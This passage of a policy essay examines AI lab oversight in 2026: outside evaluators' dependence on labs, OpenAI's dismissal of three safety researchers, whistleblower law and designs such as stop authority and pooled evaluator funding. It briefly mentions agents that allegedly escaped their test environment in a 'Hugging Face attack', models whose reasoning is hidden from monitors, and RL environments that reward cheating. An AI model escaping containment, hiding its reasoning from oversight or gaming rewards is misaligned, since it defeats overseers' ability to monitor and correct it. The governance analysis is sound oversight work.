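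Dependence has not stopped METR from publishing serious criticism. While its staff had desks at Anthropic, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Softening probably affects tone, emphasis and the choice of questions more than headline conclusions, so it is hard to detect from the published text. METR also shared its account of its own two security incidents with several of the AI companies it works with before publication, and made what it called minor wording changes after their feedback.

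## Staff who raise concerns or talk to outside evaluators

An employee who thinks she could lose her job for talking to an evaluator will probably say less, even if the evaluator's contract is generous. In 2026 more than a thousand people at the laboratories publicly asked for more caution, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack.

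### The employees' letter

In the employees' open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

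The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later. Mowshowitz reports that Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier laboratories, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

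The count shows that many people were willing to sign a request for a way to slow automated research, but not why the other 90% or so didn't sign. Some may have disagreed, while others may have missed the letter, thought it too weak or worried about their careers. The signatories didn't all want the same thing either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

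The letter's wording made such broad support possible. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised it for calling only for preparation and leaving out the full extent of the danger, so that people with different fears could sign. That was good drafting, but it makes the number of signatures less informative. An RL engineer could sign the letter and still object to a pause in her own run without contradicting herself, because the signatories asked governments to build tools and made no request of her employer. An anonymous survey about whether each company should delay its own next run would be much more informative, provided that most staff answered it.

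### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later.

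Coxon wanted researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", and suggested pacing agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some capability improvements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He also said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press, though outsiders cannot check this. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work and so had more to lose by speaking out, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

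Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of what he feared than of anything Anthropic had done. He had been at the company only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected that pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners or skip oversight steps. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic that would gain value if he made its technology sound powerful.

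### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, all worked on safety teams. Balesni and Korbak led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and Wang was a co-author. At OpenAI, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep that reasoning readable. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he also took part in the investigation. The former employees' letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing" for slowing AI development.

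The table follows The Wall Street Journal for events inside the company and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* for the date of the dismissals. Ryan Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Balesni sends Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, with company secrets removed | Balesni's account; he says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt |
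| August | Korbak talks to Greenblatt about the investigation through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app | Korbak's account; OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal |
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's model Astra uses a new technique that reveals less of its thinking | Published; OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused" |
| September | OpenAI looks for the source of the leak and asks the three to unlock their personal phones | Press reconstruction |
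| 1 October | OpenAI fires all three in simultaneous meetings | Both sides agree that it fired them |
| 7 October | A research leader tells staff that OpenAI strongly agrees with the recommendations in the three's letter | Memo that OpenAI gave to reporters |
| 8 October | The three publish the letter | Public |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals | Public |
| 29 October | Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives write to Altman about them | Public |

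The three describe different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not identify the message at fault or put anything in writing. He added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

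Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work, had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang had done wrong.

OpenAI has said publicly that an investigation found the three fired employees had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company also claimed they broke the rules more than once and mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also referred to a breach of trust that the employees' letter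 did not mention. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They recommended that the company:

- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing;
- preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models;
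- continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

OpenAI agreed with all three, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, so the dismissals did not end those partnerships. It is much harder to observe whether its researchers still talk openly to outsiders.

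### What remains disputed

Both sides accept that OpenAI fired the three, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that OpenAI had not approved Signal, and that safety researchers could criticise the company. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. This partly supports OpenAI's claim that it did not fire people for expressing concerns, but does not rule out that it fired them for helping outsiders act on those concerns.

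The main dispute is whether any of the three disclosed confidential information without permission, which they all deny. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone named here was its source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Publishing records of this coordination, if they have any, would help their case, though some of those records might also be confidential.

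Disappearing messages make the matter harder to settle, because an employee cannot show what she said and an investigator cannot check. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation from someone who later steals a phone. OpenAI could reasonably have worried about such chats with an outsider during a leak inquiry, even if every message was harmless. But it told reporters that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, so its case depends partly on facts it has not disclosed.

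The House members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked the company to maintain its September pause until there was independent oversight, although that pause had ended four weeks before the letter. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

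The letter also describes warnings that stayed inside the company. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports the House members' claim that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members took this account from The New York Times. If it is accurate, raising the concern internally was not enough.

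### Knowing in advance what to say

Greenblatt's roles in the summer show why the rules on contact matter. As an investigator, he was entitled to read the agents' transcripts. He was also arguing publicly for readable reasoning, a subject on which OpenAI had secrets it wanted to keep from him. In September, OpenAI's security team suspected him of passing secrets to reporters. Employees therefore had to know which subjects he was approved for, not just whether he was approved.

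Suppose an investigator asks an engineer why an agent's written reasoning skips a step. She is allowed to explain how the company stores transcripts, because that is part of the investigation. But if the gap comes from a new model design, the complete answer is a trade secret. She has to notice this before she replies, perhaps while several other investigators are waiting. A rule to "protect sensitive information" does not help by itself, since almost everything the investigators need is sensitive.

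Labs need a separate rule for which channels staff may use to talk to outside evaluators. If an engineer answers in the company's Slack, she can later prove that she shared only what she was allowed to share. If an evaluator who is away from the office contacts her on Signal, she needs to know whether to answer there, move the conversation or wait until the morning.

Approval can also be ambiguous. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he then shared a version with the secrets removed. Permission to discuss a subject may or may not include permission to send a document, and a colleague in the security team might disagree about which details are secret. Support from a board member or executive does not authorise a disclosure unless company policy lets that person approve it. Without such approval, an employee could break a written rule even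 if her superiors knew what she was doing.

The fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI did not respond to this request in its statement of 9 October. It said its existing policies were clear, but the people who handled its best-known outside investigation evidently understood them differently from its security team.

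Anthropic's staff may share information with METR by default, except in categories such as model architectures. This rule is easy to follow when an employee wants to describe an incident or complain about a missed test, but much harder when she worries that a new architecture will hide a model's reasoning, because the exclusion covers what she wants to discuss.

WXPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. The parties must also record formal discussions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). These rules are at least explicit, and a record could protect an employee against an accusation like the one Korbak faced. But under them, a junior engineer worried about her manager cannot talk to Apollo in detail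 without OpenAI finding out. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes her.

There is only indirect evidence that the dismissals have discouraged staff from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. An evaluator could learn more by tracking how many employees approach it unprompted, but would need a figure from before the dismissals for comparison.

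Apollo depends on OpenAI for access, but in early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial plans, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

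### The precedents of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believed OpenAI was using the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. As in the 2026 cases, the employee and the company disagreed about whether a document was safe to show to outside experts. But he says OpenAI told him explicitly which act it had fired him for, so his colleagues could at least learn what to avoid.

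In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. After the Vox report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. OpenAI withdrew the clauses, promised not to take back such shares, and released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise it.

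In July 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, 2024). In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley expressed concern that the agreements might stop staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). A company can cancel a written clause with an announcement, but it is harder to reassure staff who are trying to work out an unwritten rule from what happened to their colleagues.

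### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees for certain disclosures or to prevent those disclosures by contract. An employee has to meet three conditions:

- **Her job.** She must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many pre-training and product engineers probably would not qualify.
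- **The information.** She must have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- **The recipient.** She must tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

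The list does not include private evaluators. METR may have desks at Anthropic and permission to investigate, but its staff are not Anthropic's employees, so talking to them does not qualify. Posting on X or calling a reporter does not qualify either. An employee who talks to METR relies on her company's permission, which the company can define narrowly or withdraw.

SB 53 would not protect an engineer for telling Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a weekend, but it might protect her for telling the Attorney General. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its published safety framework. If her company had publicly claimed that the monitor ran throughout, she could have reasonable cause to report a violation. Where a laboratory publishes its promises therefore matters, because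 breaking a commitment in its framework is much easier to connect to the Act than breaking one in a chief executive's post.

The law also protects some concerns that an employee raises only with her managers, which could matter to the researchers OpenAI fired. If one of them showed that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway for legitimate reasons. But a general warning about future model designs may not describe a specific enough danger to qualify, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

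Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government or their superiors. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. An engineer who is unsure of her legal position can therefore discuss the secret with her own lawyer first. Neither law gives her a similar right to disclose it to an evaluator.

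SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who used it, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. This is more useful when a middle manager has ignored a warning than when the executives who receive the report made the decision the employee objects to. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covered a June 2024 letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California legislated for channels to boards and regulators but not to an independent organisation, a role that METR and Apollo could fill.

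On 16 November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI employees may know whether that is true, and the Attorney General's office is one of the few places where SB 53 could protect them for reporting what they know.

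## Organisational designs that could narrow the gap

Many of the laboratories' failures had ordinary causes, such as a safety team having to compete for chips with teams that had customers waiting, or an employee not knowing what she was allowed to say. Banks, reactor operators and space agencies have had similar problems, and some of their remedies would suit an AI company. Few laboratories have tried these remedies for long, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

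### A named owner and a test for each pledge

On the day a company makes a pledge, it can name one person responsible for keeping it and publish a test that outsiders could use to check whether it was kept. That person needs control over whatever the pledge restricts. For example, the head of Anthropic's infrastructure team could block accounts to enforce the company's 14-day wait, while a policy director would have to ask that team to do it.

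The test must also be one the owner can fail, such as "no capabilities account used the model before day 15" rather than "we took adequate time". Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal, which had a written test and a date, is slight evidence that this works, though the company chose the goal and assessed its own result.

An owner who knows how others will judge her may pass the test without fulfilling its purpose. She could block the listed accounts from using the finished model while engineers use a checkpoint from two days earlier, which is nearly as capable. When this happens, someone else has to revise the test, and the company should publish the old and new versions together so that readers can see whether the test became easier to pass.

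### Authority to stop a run

The people who can stop a training run usually also want it to finish. A laboratory could give the same power to a safety officer outside the research and product teams. Only the chief executive or the board could overrule the officer, and they would have to do so in writing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from technical standards. A laboratory needs independent control over waivers as much as it needs the power to stop work, because otherwise managers could exempt themselves from the safety rules.

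A safety officer may still hesitate to stop a run, because everyone can see the lost work if the run was healthy, but nobody sees an accident she prevented. Each false alarm also makes the next stop harder. The company can help by making permission for a run expire after a week unless she renews it. But renewing 200 runs a week at ten minutes each would take her 33 hours, and she would soon start approving runs without reading about them, so expiry dates make sense only for the largest or riskiest runs.

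Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest existing role, but a co-founder held it in November, and a co-founder is awkwardly placed to delay the company's products.

### Reserved staff and computing power

OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, but the team's leader said they still struggled to get it. The promise would have been harder to ignore if it had been built into the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. Under this design, the scheduler reserves a fixed share of chips for safety work, and other teams can use them only if a named executive records a decision to allow it.

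The share should refer to the company's current computing power, so that the safety team's allocation grows along with the company.

Product teams will object if chips reserved for safety work sit idle. They could borrow these chips, provided the scheduler stops the borrowed job as soon as a safety job arrives. Checkpoints let the stopped job resume later with little lost work. Staff are harder to reserve, because a manager can leave an engineer on the safety team's list while filling her week with launch work, so her safety manager, not the product manager, should write her performance review.

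A company can also meet a quota by relabelling other work as safety research. For example, it could count training a model to refuse fewer harmless questions, which makes the model more pleasant to use. An outsider would have to check how the company sorts its projects. METR had begun such a check at Anthropic when the company dropped it, so this design is still untested against relabelling, the way it is most likely to fail.

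### Internal audit that reports to the board

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, adapts an arrangement common in banking and other industries. The first line is the teams that build and run the systems, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal auditors, who check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

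RL engineers and safety researchers already do much of the work of the first two lines. Adding auditors would be the larger change. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. If it is true that OpenAI executives dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, an audit team could have taken those warnings directly to the board.

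Schuett also expected internal audit to add friction, and warned that senior managers can capture it and that its value depends on whether individual auditors recognise bad practice. That last problem is especially serious at an AI laboratory, where an auditor with a background in finance can confirm that someone reviewed an RL environment but may not notice that the environment rewards cheating. Banks with internal auditors failed in 2008, so the wide use of internal audit in banking is weak evidence that it works. Even when auditors make sure that directors know about a problem, they cannot make them act on it.

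The White House Accord already commits its signatories to having an internal team that checks controls and a board committee that receives reports. Adding a proper internal audit function would therefore require little organisational change.

### Written rules for contact with evaluators

After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff need a short document they can consult while an evaluator waits for an answer. It could list the permitted channels and sort subjects into those employees may discuss freely, those they must ask about first and those they may not discuss. It should also name a person who will answer questions within one working day.

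The most important sentence in the document would protect an employee from punishment for mistakes. The company could not punish her for what she shared after following the document or getting a written answer to her question. Security staff could reasonably refuse to extend this protection to someone who copies files in secret.

Companies can undermine such a document by moving everything interesting into the middle category. To expose this, the evaluator should receive a monthly count of how many requests employees made, how many the company refused and how long decisions took. Model architecture at Anthropic already seems to belong in the middle category. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR has no general access to it, because METR's staff may also work with competitors, but that Anthropic says it usually tries to share such details after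 internal approval when the stakes justify it. This allows more disclosure than a complete ban, but without a deadline for approval, an engineer who fears that a new design will hide a model's reasoning could still be waiting for permission to share details when the model is finished.

### What evaluators have asked for

METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced METR's new access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

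Private interviews let an employee speak without her manager learning who said what. They protect her less when only one or two people could have known what she disclosed, so evaluators should interview several people about the same subject even if the first has already answered. The company's lawyers will worry that employees might reveal secrets with no company witness present. A confidentiality agreement covers that risk, and the company can still object to including a secret when it sees the draft report.

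Prompt publication matters because findings go out of date. Ten weeks passed between METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring and the review's public summary, and its findings could have gone out of date in that time. Security researchers conventionally limit such delays with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Evaluators could likewise publish on a fixed date and withhold only the details of unfixed flaws.

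The third request, openness about limits, is the easiest to meet. METR (2026) had done this in June, when it opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can judge whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, but communications staff are experts in how it makes the company look. That is not a reason to remove a sentence, so a better agreement would leave communications staff out of the review.

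OpenAI has since taken up part of METR's thinking. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, its November announcement mentions a second assessment of its monitoring and links to METR's 14 October proposal for such assessments.

The evaluators' public letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is more ambitious. The signatories want:

- evaluators who have full editorial control, no owner among the frontier companies and no other significant business with them;
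- several organisations at each company, free to tell the public where they disagree with each other or with its staff;
- limited non-disclosure agreements, unfiltered contact with the board, and a time limit on redactions;
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report;
- the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' data.

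Contact with the board is a valuable addition because otherwise the only person who hears a finding could be an executive who wants to ignore it. Allowing evaluators to disagree in public would also help. If METR and another organisation read the same hidden evidence on acceleration and reached different conclusions, readers would learn how much those conclusions depend on judgement.

The condition on other business would exclude some current evaluators. Faculty, for example, is owned by Accenture, which announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy as large as Accenture might pass that test but fail the signatories' stricter one, because it sells a product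 together with the company it assesses.

The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, so some of them were asking for better terms for their own organisations, although they signed in a personal capacity. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed, and they have less to gain.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. If every evaluator used it, a laboratory could no longer get easier terms by turning to another evaluator. The signatories cite early examples from Transluce, METR and SecureBio. METR's is its spring pilot with four companies, which suggests that laboratories will accept such terms for a limited exercise, though they may resist them for a permanent one. An evaluator that did not use AEF-1 could still offer easier terms.

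Evaluators also need to know what to examine, which standard terms do not specify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) sets out a process in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove them. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo follows this pattern. A stated claim gives both sides something definite to argue about and lets the evaluator list the evidence needed to test it. But the developer could choose claims it expects to be verified, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

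Apollo also feared that findings might have little influence on decisions. A company could reduce this risk by promising to answer each finding in writing before it approves its next training run or release. It could still disagree with a finding, but it would have to explain why.

### Money that the company cannot withdraw

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled assessment fund that AI companies would pay for. It recounts how German business owners responded to a similar problem with steam boilers. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 of them founded an association to inspect boilers, which was the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies. As a warning, the paper cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked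 signs of fraud.

The best evidence for this design comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes the results. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

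The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that pooled money alone would have been enough. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's intentions. The factories faced a regulator that could punish them, so a truthful report could have consequences.

A fund for AI evaluators need not be very large. Placing teams of six at five laboratories would take 30 people and cost $15 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person for salary and overheads. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update, enough to cover that cost for almost five years. Donors can therefore pay for a field of this size, at least for now. They cannot supply access or free use of the models, which METR still receives from the companies. A pooled fund could buy that use at the normal price, but only a contract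 or a law could ensure that the companies keep contributing after a harsh report.

### A neutral referee for redactions

When an evaluator and a laboratory disagree about a redaction, the laboratory usually wins. A third person could settle these disputes, as US judges do when someone sues a government agency for withholding documents. The agency often has to list each item it withheld and give a reason, and the judge can read the originals in private.

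The evaluator and the company could appoint a referee for an AI report before the work begins. For each disputed passage, both sides would propose a wording, and the referee would have to choose one of the two within five working days. Baseball arbitrators settle some salary disputes this way. The method encourages moderate proposals, because a company that demands the removal of a whole page may lose to an evaluator who offers to replace one number with a range. If the referee missed the deadline, the evaluator's wording would stand.

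The referee would need technical knowledge, no financial interest in any laboratory and permission to read secrets. Few people meet all three requirements. Because the field is small, the referee may also know both sides and hope to work with one of them later. Publishing the number of disputes and who won them would help readers notice a referee who always agreed with the company.

Laboratories may object that one more person would learn their secrets, but the referee would see only the disputed passages and could read them on the laboratory's premises.

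### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic justifies embedding by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners in its offices to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

| Feature | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | The law gives the regulator a right to examine the bank | Anthropic invited METR |
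| Choice of people | The regulator decides | METR supplies staff under an agreement with Anthropic |
| Response to a refusal | The regulator can punish the bank | METR can complain in public or leave |
| Response to a serious danger | The regulator can order changes | METR can publish its finding |
| What the public learns | Usually little, because examination findings are confidential | METR's conclusions, subject to redaction |

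Bank examiners and AI evaluators differ most in legal power. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in management. In extreme cases, the authorities can close the bank. An evaluator has no legal power to block a model's training or release. Hill thought evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company picked them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026).

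Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto. He thought they could still find risks the developer had missed and make sure it knew about them when it made its decision. This is useful only if knowing about the risks would change what the company does.

The last row of the table is one where evaluators are better placed than bank examiners. An examiner who thinks her superiors are ignoring a danger is generally not allowed to tell the public, whereas METR was free to publish its view that Anthropic's risk report had understated the acceleration of the company's research. Publication partly makes up for evaluators' lack of legal powers, so control over reports matters more at a laboratory than at a bank.

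Resident supervision seems to reduce risk. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar American banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than an equally large one in a district with bigger banks. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. But these supervisors had legal powers, so the result does not establish that observation alone would reduce risk.

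Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

Some supervisors grow too close to the firms they inspect. After the 2008 crisis, the Columbia University finance professor David Beim led an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. His team found that supervisors deferred too readily to banks, and some interviewees spoke of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Hill also raised the problem of closeness, and added that continuous supervision is expensive and may favour large firms.

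Nuclear regulation is a similar cautionary case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating reactor site and moves them after some years to keep them objective. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission had earlier let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to limit the financial impact on the owner. Resident inspectors had worked at the site for years, but the leniency came from officials above them.

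Rotating staff would be harder for AI evaluators, because each new person needs months to learn how a laboratory works and few people could fill the role. An easier measure is to have a colleague who has never worked inside the company review every draft. According to Clubic, METR already keeps its team at Anthropic apart even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. This separation protects secrets but limits who could do such a review.

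Even if a government gives AI evaluators legal authority, it could later weaken that authority, as the example of bank examiners suggests. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

### Audit laws and the power to block a model

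An audit requirement like the one in Illinois' SB 315 would prevent a laboratory from turning away every evaluator. This would strengthen each evaluator's position in negotiations, although the laboratory could still look for a lenient one.

California legislators have also tried to address the quality of auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, where people could report misconduct. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that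 rated them.

None of these designs lets an evaluator stop a dangerous model. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated comes closer. The Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A judge would make the binding decision, rather than the company or the evaluator. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained the bill's aim in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

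Mowshowitz's main objection was that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with a strong enough federal standard. Cimino replied that any override should be narrow, and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators. One national rule would be easier for companies to follow, but a weak one could remove stronger audit duties that states had already created.

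A court would also need evidence, and few evaluators could prove that a model would cause harm. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. A law could instead require the developer to show that its safeguards work, as OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training would, and let the evaluator test that argument.

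### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act without an AI law. California sued OpenAI under general rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

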